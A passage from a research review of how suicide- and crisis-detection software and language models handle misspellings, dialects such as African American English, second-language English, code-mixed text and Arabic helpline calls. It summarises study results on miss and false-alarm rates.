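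A more realistic test needs real writing, preferably by adults. Rose and Chakraborty cite Goodman and colleagues, who developed an email-writing aid with dyslexic adults and described the lack of a public collection of such writing as a basic obstacle. Rose and Chakraborty say their dataset addresses this gap, but their network processes single words, so their study does not test whether software can correctly interpret a whole message.

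### Teenagers' phone entries

The closest direct evidence comes from teenagers' everyday typing, which is full of slang, abbreviations and errors. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) used an app that recorded, with consent, what participants typed on their phones. Trained staff read 171,468 messages, searches and other entries from 22 teenagers and marked 749 entries (0.44%) as related to suicide.

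The team then compared a word list built for teenagers with GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 OpenAI model prompted with instructions and eight labelled examples. Both found 86% of the suicide-related entries. However, 57% of the entries flagged by the word list were truly suicide-related, compared with 36% of those flagged by GPT-4o mini. These figures imply roughly 490 false alarms from the word list and about 1,150 from the model.

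The list also did better than two older ones, including a version of Cerebral's. Its developers had adapted it using Reddit posts and 12,000 other entries from one of the two groups of teenagers in the test. This suggests that a simple detector can work on informal writing if its developers study how the users write. GPT-4o mini had not been adapted this way, so the comparison does not show that word lists are generally better than language models.

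These figures measure whether a detector finds any mention of suicide, including jokes and messages about other people. In a follow-up analysis, GPT-4o mini had the harder task of finding serious statements about the writer's own current suicidal thoughts or behaviour among 8,247 entries that the list had flagged in one of the two groups. It missed 35% of these statements, and only 34% of the entries it selected contained one.

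The study provides much less evidence about dyslexia. GPT-3.5 corrected the spelling of at least some of the entries before the main test, so the results partly reflect detection on corrected text. The supplement separately reports the analysis without spelling correction. Half of the 22 teenagers came from a group that excluded anyone with a neurodevelopmental disorder, a category that includes dyslexia. Accuracy varied widely between individuals, but the team did not link this to how well each teenager spelled.

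### Medical advice when the wording changes

Medical triage is a useful proxy for crisis detection because software must decide from a patient's own words how urgently they need help. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit in nine ways while trying to keep the medical facts the same. Simple rules inserted typos or extra spaces and changed capitalization. A language model made other versions more expressive or hesitant.

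Four models, including GPT-4, then answered the patients. The first two columns of figures below show how much more often their advice about managing at home changed than it did when they answered the same text again. The last column comes from a separate test of diagnosis on 1,333 cases presented in four formats. All figures are in percentage points.

| Change to the text | Any change in advice | Change towards managing at home | Fall in diagnostic accuracy |
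|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 6.5 to 7.5 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 6.7 to 9.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 6.3 to 7.7 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | not tested |
| Expressive wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | not tested |

Typos made the advice less stable but did not clearly push it towards staying at home, although the models were 1.9 points more likely to withdraw advice to see a clinician. Lower-case text harmed diagnosis about as much as typos did, even though it left every word intact. *The Medium is the Message* concludes that the models react to changes in the text generally, which seems right, so the typo results are weak evidence of a specific problem with spelling. Expressive wording had the largest effect on advice, which is worrying because people in crisis often write emotionally.

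In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, the same group (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether human readers react to wording as models do. Thirty-six medical students judged altered and unaltered cases, and their decisions changed less than the models' did when the style or the patient's gender changed. The students agreed with one another only moderately, so their judgments were an imperfect standard.

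*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead used 7,356 judgements from ten qualified physicians. The full benchmark has 6,232 scenarios, which vary the patient's gender and tone but not the spelling. On unaltered cases, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority decision 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the patient wrote more expressively.

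Because some rewrites may have accidentally changed the medical facts, the team repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average across the changes in gender and tone, and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13. MedGemma-27B lost only 1.3 despite being the least accurate model on unaltered text, so a good score on clean text is a poor guide to how stable a model will be.

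The two main studies differ on the direction of the errors. In the 2025 study, altered text led models to recommend less care. In the 2026 study, models tended to recommend too much care, often more so after the text was altered. The studies used different models, cases and measures, so both findings may be right. For crisis detection, a change in wording could therefore lead to more misses or more false alarms, and developers would have to measure which.

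### When low literacy affects more than spelling

People with low literacy often send short messages, and a message like "cant do this no more" could be about a job, a relationship or suicide. Staff in the keyboard study could look at the surrounding messages, but Bloom and colleagues report that they still found about 5% of entries unclear. When a message is unclear, a chatbot can ask the person what they mean.

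Missing details affect some models more than others. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) removed different kinds of information from medical benchmark questions. GPT-4o's performance stayed fairly stable, but Gemini 1.5 Flash's depended more on the patient's medical history. Even the shortened questions contained far more information than a one-line message does.

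Some people write as they speak, with pauses, repetition and digressions. In *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 3,600 sets of patient descriptions, each with a clear version and two increasingly rambling ones. They trained three small models on clear text and used them to predict the diagnosis.

BERT's accuracy fell from 98.3% on clear descriptions to 79.2% on the most rambling ones, and Flan-T5's fell from 97.1% to 87.1%. But ClinicalBERT did slightly better on the most rambling text (86.2%) than on the middle version (83.8%). Training on some rambling text might have reduced the losses. A language model wrote the descriptions to imitate how patients talk, and they were up to 390 words long, so they are a poor substitute for short messages from people with low literacy.

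Dictation avoids spelling but introduces other errors. Speech recognition software normally outputs real words, so its mistakes tend to be the kind that are hardest to notice, and a dictated message can look clean but contain words the person never said. The transcript may also lose the pauses and tone of voice that would have helped a listener. None of the studies above tested these effects.

People may also express distress through physical symptoms or daily troubles, writing that they cannot sleep, that their chest feels heavy or that they have no money for rent, without mentioning sadness or death. People with higher literacy do this too, but someone with few written words for feelings may rely on it more. Chatbots could easily answer such a message as a medical or money question, just as those tested by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues often answered hints literally.

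Such complaints can carry some information about risk. In the Polish survey, Misiak and colleagues found that insomnia and unemployment were each associated with suicidal thoughts after adjustment for other factors. But most people who sleep badly or lose a job are not suicidal, so a detector that flagged every such message would raise far too many false alarms. The detector would need to consider several complaints together, or the chatbot would need to ask a simple question about how the person is coping.

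## Messages in African American English and other English dialects

A detector trained mainly on standard English can treat a message in a dialect as unusual even when the message contains no errors. The evidence closest to crisis detection is about depression rather than suicide, and it compares Black and White users without recording who wrote in a dialect. Studies that vary the dialect mostly use proxy tasks, such as recognising emotions, toxic language or harmful requests for images.

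### Depression in Black and White users' Facebook posts

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) examined whether software can recognise depression equally well in Black and White Americans' writing. Participants shared their Facebook posts and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question survey of depression severity. One question is about thoughts of death or self-harm, but the researchers used only the total score. They chose 434 Black and 434 White participants of similar age and gender from an initial 2,179 people. The typical White participant had posted about 14,300 words and the typical Black participant about 12,600.

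The team trained a separate model on each group's posts to predict depression scores from words, short phrases and topics, then tested both models on both groups. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Model trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
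| Black users' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The predictions accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores, measured by the squared correlation, when the team trained and tested on White participants, but under 2% when they trained and tested on Black participants. Models that used BERT's vectors instead of word counts had a similar gap, with correlations of 0.35 for White participants and 0.06 for Black participants.

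Suppose that both sets of scores follow a bell curve and that a service flags the 10% of people with the highest predicted scores. It would find about 26% of the most depressed tenth of users at a correlation of 0.39, and about 14% at 0.13, which is not much better than the 10% it would find by picking people at random. Both figures are far too low for a crisis detector.

Some well-known signs of depression also depended on race. White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often. Black participants used these words more than White participants overall, but no more often when they were more depressed. Five topics, including despair, self-criticism and worthlessness, were also associated with more severe depression only in White participants. The team found no significant racial difference for the other 18 negative topics, so the two groups' language of depression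 may overlap considerably.

### Why the models did worse for Black users

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways the study did not measure, such as other kinds of words, tone of voice or speed of speech. If Black participants had used different words for depression, training a model on their posts should have helped, and it did not. But 434 people may be too few for a model to learn expressions that each person uses rarely.

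Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, notes that models usually do best on the kind of data they were trained on, yet the model trained on Black participants did better on White ones. This may be chance, since the difference between 0.20 and 0.13 is within normal random variation for groups of this size. The difference between 0.39 and 0.13 is much too large to be chance.

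De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, thinks the public setting may be responsible, since many people hide mental illness on social media and Black users may be especially careful because of prejudice and racism. This could also explain Wang's result. If both groups use similar words for depression but Black users post them less often, a model trained on either group would tend to do better on White users.

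The two groups supplied similar amounts of text, so a shortage of data cannot explain the whole gap. The general-purpose tools may have contributed. De Freitas notes that BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, while newer models have been trained on far more everyday writing. Wang adds that the team used BERT's vectors unchanged, and that further training would probably have improved the predictions. However, the models based on word counts had a similar gap, which neither point explains.

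The PHQ-9 survey may also work less well for some groups, as the psychologist Ryan Boyd argues in Gupta's article *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*. Rai and colleagues cite two studies that found the PHQ-9 measures depression comparably across racial groups, which makes this explanation less likely.

Testing the disclosure explanation requires looking at more private settings, which Rai told Gupta was the necessary next step. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) tested two models on transcripts of clinical interviews. Mental-RoBERTa, a small model that the team had trained further on such interviews, missed 54% of the depressed African American participants and 29% of the depressed White ones. It also missed all three depressed Hispanic participants.

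GPT-4o mini, given only a short instruction and one labelled example, had a balanced accuracy of 84% for African American participants and 66% for White participants. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of depressed and non-depressed people classified correctly. This result is weak evidence against the idea that depression does not show in Black people's language. Only nine of the African American participants were depressed, so each one the model missed added 11 percentage points to the miss rate for that group.

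If disclosure is the main explanation, the Facebook results apply more to software that scans public posts than to chatbots, because someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die has already disclosed it. The results may still be relevant to people who only hint at how they feel, since a detector then has to rely on indirect signs, which may differ between groups.

### Race is not dialect

Rai and colleagues recorded participants' race but not their dialect. Many Black Americans write in standard English, at least some of the time, and some people who are not Black use features of AAE, so the study can't show whether AAE caused any of the gap. To find out, researchers could compare Black writers who use AAE with Black writers who do not, or give a detector the same message in AAE and in standard English.

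If AAE grammar confuses a detector, developers should give it more examples of AAE. If the detector instead relies on signs of distress that are less common among Black users, those examples will not help, and the problem will also affect Black people who write in standard English.

A model can also favor people with typically Black names and still penalize writers of AAE. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 language models to judge people from short texts about them or by them. When the texts differed only in a person's name, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more hireable than people with typically White names, by an average of 3 percentage points. When the texts differed in dialect, all 19 rated the AAE writers as less hireable, by an average of 31 points.

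Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected, and perhaps overcorrected, the bias that is easiest to check, but have left dialect bias largely untouched. This is a guess, because the study did not examine how developers trained the models. The study does show that a developer who tests a crisis detector by changing the user's name or stated race could miss a dialect problem.

### Anger, joy and sadness in AAE tweets

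Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, measured dialect in the text itself. They collected 2.7 million tweets posted in the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014 and used software to score features of AAE. These included the habitual "be", missing forms of "to be" and "done" for completed actions ("she done left already"). The team put each feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and took the average, which they call dialect density:

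density = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ) / *n*

The team counted 15 features, so a tweet that scored 1 on one feature and 0 on the others would have a density of 0.067, just below the 0.07 they treated as high. Tweets from neighbourhoods with more Black residents tended to have higher density (correlation 0.68), so the measure does seem to capture AAE.

People then labelled the emotions in 875 tweets, about half of them high-density. For the high-density tweets, the team used only the labels of three African American annotators fluent in AAE as the correct answers, so that a model would not be scored as right for misreading a tweet the way an outsider might.

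SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier based on BERT, wrongly detected anger in 25% of low-density tweets without anger and in 60% of high-density ones. GPT-4o mini made this mistake less often, but its false-alarm rate was 2.8 times as high for high-density tweets as for low-density ones. It also missed joy four times as often in high-density tweets, although it seldom missed joy overall. GPT-4o mini showed these gaps even though it was the most accurate of the seven models tested.

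The results for sadness matter more for crisis detection. SpanEmo missed sadness about three times as often in high-density tweets, and the other strong models missed it 1.3 to 1.5 times as often. These figures are less certain than those for anger because the fluent annotators often disagreed about sadness. In 26 high-density tweets, one annotator saw strong sadness and another saw none.

Swearing explains part of the problem. Two features in the density measure involve words that many people consider profane, including the n-word, which AAE speakers often use without hostility. The models and the annotators who did not speak AAE relied more on these words when judging emotion than the fluent annotators did. AAE messages without them might therefore cause fewer false alarms, but people in acute distress often swear, so a crisis detector would still need to handle this language.

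SpanEmo's rates also depend on the threshold. The team counted an emotion as present if its score was at least 0.05, which is very low. A higher threshold could widen or narrow the gap between the groups.

Newer language models appear to have a similar bias. In Törnberg's experiment, all 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, were more likely to call a message angry when it was written in AAE than in standard English. The difference averaged 15 percentage points and was statistically significant for nine of the models. Each pair of messages had the same meaning, so emotional content could not explain the difference. But Törnberg tested only 20 pairs and created them by adding AAE features from a list, which may not produce the mixture of features found in real messages.

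Emotion detection is one of the closer proxies for crisis detection, because both require software to infer how a writer feels. The results make it likely that some detectors misread distress in AAE. They don't show how often detectors miss suicidal messages, which may contain much clearer statements than an ordinary sad tweet.

### What happens if a detector mistakes despair for anger

The effect of such a mistake depends on how the classifier calculates its scores. Some classifiers make the categories compete, so that their probabilities add up to 100%. The probability of category *i* is then

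*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + … )

where each *z* is the evidence for one category. Suppose a message has a *z* of 1.0 for distress, 0.5 for anger and 0 for neither. The probability of distress is 51%. If dialect features raise the *z* for anger to 1.5, the probability of distress drops to 33%, although the evidence for distress is the same. A service with a threshold of 40% would now miss the message.

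Other classifiers score each category separately, so overestimating anger doesn't change the distress score, and the service can flag the message for both. This is safer because people can be angry and suicidal at the same time, but it doesn't help if the classifier also misses words that express sadness. Dorn and colleagues found both kinds of error in AAE tweets but did not report how often a model made both on the same tweet.

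If a service mislabels a message as angry, it might send the message to staff who handle abuse rather than crises, or its chatbot might try to calm an argument instead of asking about suicide. The most serious mistake would be to treat a person at risk as a threat to others. A crisis detector that had learned to treat anger as a warning sign could also raise more false alarms for messages in AAE.

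### Toxicity classifiers that flag harmless AAE

Researchers have known since at least 2019 that toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless AAE. That year, Sap and colleagues found that popular collections of labelled tweets linked AAE with toxicity, and that classifiers trained on these collections learned the same link. Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on several collections the same year, and these labelled AAE tweets as abusive more often than tweets in standard English.

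Such comparisons are hard to interpret when the tweets in the two dialects differ in content, because one set may contain more abuse. A paired test avoids this problem by comparing versions of the same message in each dialect. In Törnberg's pairs, 18 of the 19 language models were more likely to call the AAE version toxic, by an average of 9 percentage points. The bias therefore persisted when developers moved from small classifiers to general language models.

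Dialect can probably change a crisis detector's score when the meaning stays the same, as it does with toxicity classifiers, but the errors may not run in the same direction. A toxicity classifier is trained to predict whether annotators found a text offensive, while a crisis detector is trained to predict whether they thought the writer was at risk. If annotators are quick to see offence in AAE but slow to see despair, the toxicity classifier will flag AAE too often and the crisis detector will flag it too rarely.

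If a service runs a toxicity classifier alongside its crisis detector, it might block or refuse a message from someone in crisis because the message contains swearing.

### Image filters that err in opposite directions

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, show that even filters built for the same job can treat a dialect differently. In August 2026 they published an audit of filters that screen requests to image generators. They started with 4,616 prompts in standard American English, 2,216 of them harmful and 2,400 harmless, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five other varieties:

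- AAE
- Chicano English, which Spanish has influenced and many Mexican Americans speak
- colloquial Singapore English
- Indian English
- Jamaican English, which differs the most from standard English in its vocabulary and pronouns

This produced 23,080 pairs, each with a standard and a dialect version of the same request. The team tested three filters that check the prompt's text. NSFW-T is a small open classifier related to BERT, LatentGuard compares the prompt's vector with those of known harmful concepts, and OpenAI's moderation tool gives separate scores for several kinds of harm. The table shows each filter's false-alarm rate on harmless prompts, followed by its miss rate on harmful ones.

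| Variety | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI's moderation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% / 28.4% | 3.8% / 62.7% | 0.2% / 70.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% / 11.9% | 8.1% / 47.6% | 0.1% / 73.1% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% / 23.9% | 2.8% / 54.8% | 0.2% / 71.8% |
| Singapore English | 21.3% / 25.9% | 8.6% / 58.1% | 0.3% / 71.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% / 30.6% | 1.3% / 65.4% | 0.2% / 70.2% |
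| Jamaican English | 8.0% / 26.8% | 6.5% / 58.3% | 0.2% / 74.6% |

NSFW-T's false-alarm rate doubled for AAE and almost tripled for Chicano English, from 15.58% to 43.75%. One prompt, for a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it, scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in AAE. That increase, about 3.4 on the logit scale, is enough to change the classification from clearly harmless to flagged.

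NSFW-T and LatentGuard both missed fewer harmful prompts in AAE but flagged more harmless ones, as if their thresholds had been lowered for AAE users only. Kim and colleagues describe LatentGuard as flagging harmful dialect prompts too often, but flagging a harmful prompt is correct. AAE users were worse off because more of their harmless prompts were flagged.

OpenAI's tool had the opposite problem. It detected 30.01% of harmful prompts in standard English, but 3.11 percentage points fewer in AAE and 4.60 points fewer in Jamaican English. These are relative drops of about 10% and 15%, while its false-alarm rate hardly changed. The tool's detection rate was low even in standard English, partly because more than a quarter of the harmful prompts were about cartoon characters, logos or political figures, which a general moderation tool may have no reason to flag.

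The team also checked whether the image generator was responsible. Without any safety system, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced about the same level of harmful content for prompts in every variety of English. PromptGuard is a safety system that changes the text vectors before the generator uses them. By the team's rough measure, it disrupted harmless images for 20% of prompts in standard English, 44% in AAE and 50% in Chicano English. Another safety system, which acts while the generator creates the image, disrupted about 1% or fewer in every variety. The problem with harmless prompts therefore seems to arise mostly when the safety system processes the text.

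A language model wrote the dialect prompts, and no native speakers checked them. A second model translated them back into standard English, and an automatic evaluator judged that over 98% of these translations had the same content as the originals. This shows that the rewriting largely preserved the meaning, but the check didn't test whether people would write this way. Exaggerated dialect could make the gaps look larger than they are.

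### Separating dialect from random typos

A filter might react to anything unfamiliar, in which case the dialect results would say little about dialect. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding random typos to the standard prompts. A program replaced, deleted or swapped letters until the typos had moved the prompt's vector as far from the original as the dialect version had. The team repeated this with five sets of typos and calculated

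dialect-specific change = change with dialect − change with typos

The figures below are in percentage points. Positive figures mean that the filter flagged more prompts.

| Filter and type of prompt | Variety | Change with dialect | Change with typos | Dialect-specific change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, harmless | AAE | +16.8 | 0.0 | +16.8 |
| NSFW-T, harmless | Chicano English | +28.2 | −0.1 | +28.3 |
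| LatentGuard, harmless | AAE | +4.3 | +3.1 | +1.2 |
| LatentGuard, harmful | AAE | +15.1 | −3.6 | +18.8 |
| OpenAI's tool, harmful | AAE | −3.1 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| OpenAI's tool, harmful | Jamaican English | −4.6 | −2.8 | −1.8 |

Typos hardly affected NSFW-T's false alarms, so something about AAE and Chicano English must have increased them. A retraining experiment in the same paper suggests that a lack of dialect examples in the training data can cause such false alarms.

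The result is less clear for OpenAI's tool. Typos alone caused more than a third of the drop in detection for AAE and about 60% of the drop for Jamaican English. General trouble with unfamiliar text therefore explains much of both drops, especially for Jamaican English.

Indian English hardly changed NSFW-T's results, which Kim and colleagues also take as evidence that the filters react to particular dialects and not to unfamiliar grammar in general. This evidence is weak for the harmful prompts, because the Indian English versions were almost identical to the originals by the team's measure of similarity. It is better for the harmless prompts, where Indian English and Singapore English moved the vectors by nearly the same amount, but false alarms rose by 0.1 points for Indian English and 5.7 for Singapore English.

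The team measured similarity with CLIP, a model that links text and images. This is a weakness because typos and dialect that CLIP rates as equally unusual may not be equally unusual for a filter that processes words differently. Random typos also differ from dyslexic writers' phonetic spellings, so the small effect of typos on NSFW-T does not show that it would handle those spellings well.

Image filtering is the proxy task furthest from crisis detection. The prompts describe scenes, often in strings of keywords, and the 14 categories of harmful prompt did not include self-harm. A person in crisis writes about their own state, so neither the size nor the direction of these errors can predict how a crisis detector would treat the same dialect. The study's design is more useful than its figures because it holds meaning constant and separates the effect of dialect from that of unfamiliar spelling,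 which neither the Facebook study nor the emotion study could do.

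## Second-language English, mixed languages and regional varieties of other languages

A non-native English speaker can write to a chatbot in English, their first language or a mixture of the two, and a detector may score the same distress differently in each. Researchers have tested detection on real helpline conversations in Arabic and German, but there appears to be no direct evidence for second-language English. The closest studies are about everyday writing tasks and translation.

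### How fluency in English affects a chatbot's reply

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested whether chatbots give worse answers to people who write less fluent English. They took real requests in Chinese, such as for help with an email or a story, and had a language model translate each one into English at several levels of skill. Content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capital letters) each had a separate level, from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent). The least fluent version of one request includes the line "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". The resulting collection, FABLE, holds 190,911 prompts.

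The team gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open models. Another language model rated each reply from 1 to 5, comparing it with an accurate translation of the original request. A regression then estimated how much each aspect of the writing contributed when the others stayed the same:

quality = *a* + *b*₁ × content + *b*₂ × vocabulary + *b*₃ × grammar + *b*₄ × mechanics + *b*₅ × log₁₀(model size) + other factors

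The team left out organisation because its scores overlapped too much with the others. A prompt that was one level better in one of the four remaining respects got a reply that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher (the first four *b* values). Replies from a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. Someone who wrote one level worse in all four respects would lose 0.26 to 0.46 points, more than they would lose by switching to a model a tenth of the size.

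Zhou and colleagues conclude that wording and the flow of ideas matter more than surface mistakes, but their results support this only for the style of the replies. Prompts with weak content, poor organisation or a narrow vocabulary got replies with the same faults, while the models did not copy users' spelling mistakes. Content and mechanics had the largest effects on the quality of the replies, so spelling and punctuation do seem to matter.

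Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, also found that spelling mattered. They added simulated errors to instructions asking six models to translate sentences. Misspellings lowered the quality of the output, but the simplified phrasing typical of learners did little harm. The models mostly erred by adding unwanted text or answering in the wrong language, and the translations themselves remained good. However, the sentences to be translated contained no added errors. In crisis detection, any errors are in the message itself, which is the only evidence available.

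FABLE also tests something quite different from crisis detection. All its prompts are writing tasks, and although crisis messages are often short, the team removed the shortest 5% of prompts and most of the others under 30 tokens. They also removed any that mixed languages. People who checked 100 of the translations gave them an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, so some replies may have lost points for leaving out details that were missing from the translated prompt.

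### Distress in a translated idiom

A Spanish speaker who feels crushed may say that their soul has fallen to their feet. Translated word for word into English, the sentence has correct spelling and grammar, so a spelling corrector will not change it. It also contains none of the words that a classifier trained on English is likely to associate with despair, so the classifier may miss the message.

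FABLE counts idiom as part of vocabulary, which had one of the smaller effects on the quality of replies. This offers little reassurance for crisis detection, because a message about distress may consist of a single idiom, while someone who gets a phrase wrong when asking for help with an email has usually made the request clear elsewhere. A large chatbot trained on a lot of Spanish may recognise the original expression more easily than a small classifier trained on English, but neither study tested this.

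Models' tendency to match the user's writing could also affect the reply. Zhou and colleagues treat simpler vocabulary in a reply as a loss, which makes sense when the user wants a polished email. Plain words would help a person in crisis who reads English slowly, but a badly organised reply would not, especially if the referral was hard to find.

### How often people mix languages when they write to a health service

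In *Prevalence of code mixing in semi-formal patient communication in low resource languages*, Obrocka, Gqaza and colleagues (2019) studied 182,000 questions sent to MomConnect, a South African government service for pregnant women and mothers. Native speakers labelled a random sample of 400 questions, of which 44 (11%) mixed languages. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 8% and 14%. Another 76.5% were entirely in English, although only 56% of users had registered in English in 2017. This suggests that some users who had chosen another language still wrote in English.

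A service with a separate word list or classifier for each language must first identify the language of each message. The team tried this with Polyglot, a tool that recognises 196 languages, by splitting each question into four pieces and labelling each piece. Polyglot labelled 77.5% of the 400 questions correctly, barely more than the 76.5% it would have got by calling every question English. In another sample of questions, all of which it had labelled as isiZulu, about 20% mixed languages. A crisis message with the same wrong label would go to an isiZulu detector, which might miss the English part.

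Large language models do not need this step, since they process any mixture of languages with the same token vocabulary. Better language identifiers may also have appeared since 2019. The study's questions were about pregnancy and babies, so it does not show how often people code-switch in a crisis.

### Hindi-English collections of suicidal messages

Researchers have built collections of suicidal messages in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, but the original messages were not in Hinglish. Agarwal and Dhingra (2021), in *Deep Learning Based Approach For Detecting Suicidal Ideation in Code-Mixed Hindi-English*, collected 6,533 English posts from Reddit. The 3,098 suicidal examples came from a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and the rest from forums about topics such as jokes, history and cute animals. They then used software to convert all the posts into Hinglish.

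Four older kinds of classifier labelled between 51% and 61% of the posts correctly. Calling every post harmless would have scored 53%. IndicBERT, a relative of BERT trained on Indian languages, scored 98.5%.

That near-perfect score is a poor guide to performance on real messages. The models only had to distinguish posts about suicide from posts about jokes and animals, whereas a service must distinguish a suicidal person from one who is sad, joking about death or doing homework on the subject. Agarwal and Dhingra also describe no separate test set. They chose the best version of each neural model using the same held-out posts they scored it on, which tends to inflate the scores, and they did not report miss and false-alarm rates.

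*Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Code-Mixed Hindi-English Social Media Text* (Majumder, Mimansa and Singh, 2025) also used 6,533 samples from Reddit and software that generates mixed text, so the two collections probably overlap. An English version of BERT did best overall, with 88.2% correct. IndicBERT did slightly worse overall, at least 10 percentage points below its 2021 score, and missed 11% of the suicidal posts. Such a large difference on such similar data suggests that the results depend heavily on how each team ran its test.

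Converted posts also don't reflect how bilingual people choose when to switch languages. Someone might describe their day in English and switch to Hindi for the most important sentence, and conversion software can't identify which sentence that would be.

Real Hinglish takes far more work to collect. *Detection of Emotions in Hindi-English Code Mixed Text Data* (2021) describes collecting 5,986 sentences from Twitter and video comments, of which 1,589 remained after filtering and labelling. The dataset leaves out disgust and surprise because too few sentences expressed them. Suicidal messages would be rarer still. At the rate Bloom and colleagues found in teenagers' phone entries, about seven of the 1,589 sentences would be related to suicide.

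### Languages typed in Latin letters

Most people who mix languages on social media type everything in Latin letters because switching keyboards mid-message is awkward, according to *Mixed Script Identification Using Automated DNN Hyperparameter Optimization*. *Social media text analytics of Malayalam–English code-mixed using deep learning* gives the same reason why speakers of Malayalam, a language of southern India, use Latin letters.

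Hindi has standard spellings in Devanagari but not in Latin letters, so people type the word for "no" as "nahi", "nahin" or "nahee". If three important words in a message each have four common spellings, there are 4³ = 64 ways to write them, and a classifier's training data will include only some of those combinations.

Software that converts text may also choose spellings that few people use. One sample in Agarwal and Dhingra's collection has "caahtaa" for "want", a letter-by-letter spelling of a word more often typed as "chahta". A classifier trained on such text could learn tokens that seldom appear in real messages. Several systems had already shown high miss rates on Romanised Hindi in the hate-speech tests by Sabadin and colleagues.

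### Helpline calls in Levantine Arabic

Research on detecting suicidal thoughts has concentrated on English and a few other widely used languages. The systematic review *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation* lists English collections of 69,600 Reddit posts and 112,969 tweets. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning, deep learning, and ensemble learning models*, Woldegiorgis, Abebe and colleagues (2026) note that comparable work is lacking in languages such as Amharic, which is widely spoken in Ethiopia.

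Arabic has many more speakers, but they learn to write Modern Standard Arabic at school and speak a regional dialect at home, which they are likely to use when they call a helpline. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) built what they believe is the first suicide-risk classifier for calls in Levantine Arabic, the dialect group that includes Lebanese. They worked with Lebanon's only suicide prevention helpline, where software transcribed calls of five to ten minutes and removed names so that the recordings never left the service.

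The study used 383 calls in which operators had recorded answers to standard questions about suicidal thoughts. The team trained models on two yes-or-no tasks: finding callers who wished to be dead or had general thoughts of suicide, and finding those who had a method, an intention or a plan. The test sets contained 75 and 60 calls.

The table shows miss rates and false-alarm rates for two 70-billion-parameter models, before and after further training on the helpline's calls. One is an Arabic-specialised model that was run on the original transcripts, and the other is a general model that was run on English translations.

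| Model | Wish to be dead or general thoughts: misses / false alarms | Method, intention or plan: misses / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic model, before training | 87% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Arabic model, after training | 26% / 28% | 33% / 7% |
| General model in English, before training | 62% / 22% | 39% / 14% |
| General model in English, after training | 23% / 25% | 11% / 14% |

Before training, the Arabic model flagged no callers, so it raised no false alarms but missed all 18 who had a method, an intention or a plan. After training, it flagged 12 of the 18, and the general model flagged 16.

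Three smaller models related to BERT, two of them trained on Arabic dialects, made the opposite error. They flagged 97% to 100% of the callers with general suicidal thoughts, but also all or nearly all of the callers without such thoughts. One of the three improved a great deal with longer training.

A common summary figure, the F1 score, can hide both kinds of failure:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

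In the 75-call test, 39 callers had suicidal thoughts. A model that flags everyone would correctly flag all 39 but raise 36 false alarms. Its F1 would be 78/114, or 0.68, which looks respectable. Ma and colleagues averaged this score with the F1 for callers without suicidal thoughts, which is 0 for this model, so its average would be 0.34. In the 60-call test, a model that flags nobody would average 0.41. The two averages are similarly poor, although flagging everyone would overwhelm staff with false alarms and flagging nobody would miss every caller in danger.

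### Does translating into English help?

The models in the table differ in more than language, so a fairer comparison uses the same model on the Arabic calls and their English translations. Ma and colleagues did this with five language models. All five found more of the callers with general suicidal thoughts in English than in Arabic. Four also found more of the callers with a method, an intention or a plan, and the fifth found the same number. The general model in the table found 10 of these 18 callers in Arabic and 16 in English. Ma and colleagues suggest that the models' much greater exposure to English makes up for what the translation loses.

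With only 18 such callers, this could be partly luck. For the two trained models in the table, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 56% in Arabic and from 3% to 33% in English. The team also found that 29 of the 438 transcripts (almost 7%) came out garbled or incomplete in translation, and removed those calls from both versions. A helpline that translated every call before checking it would have to deal with such failures.

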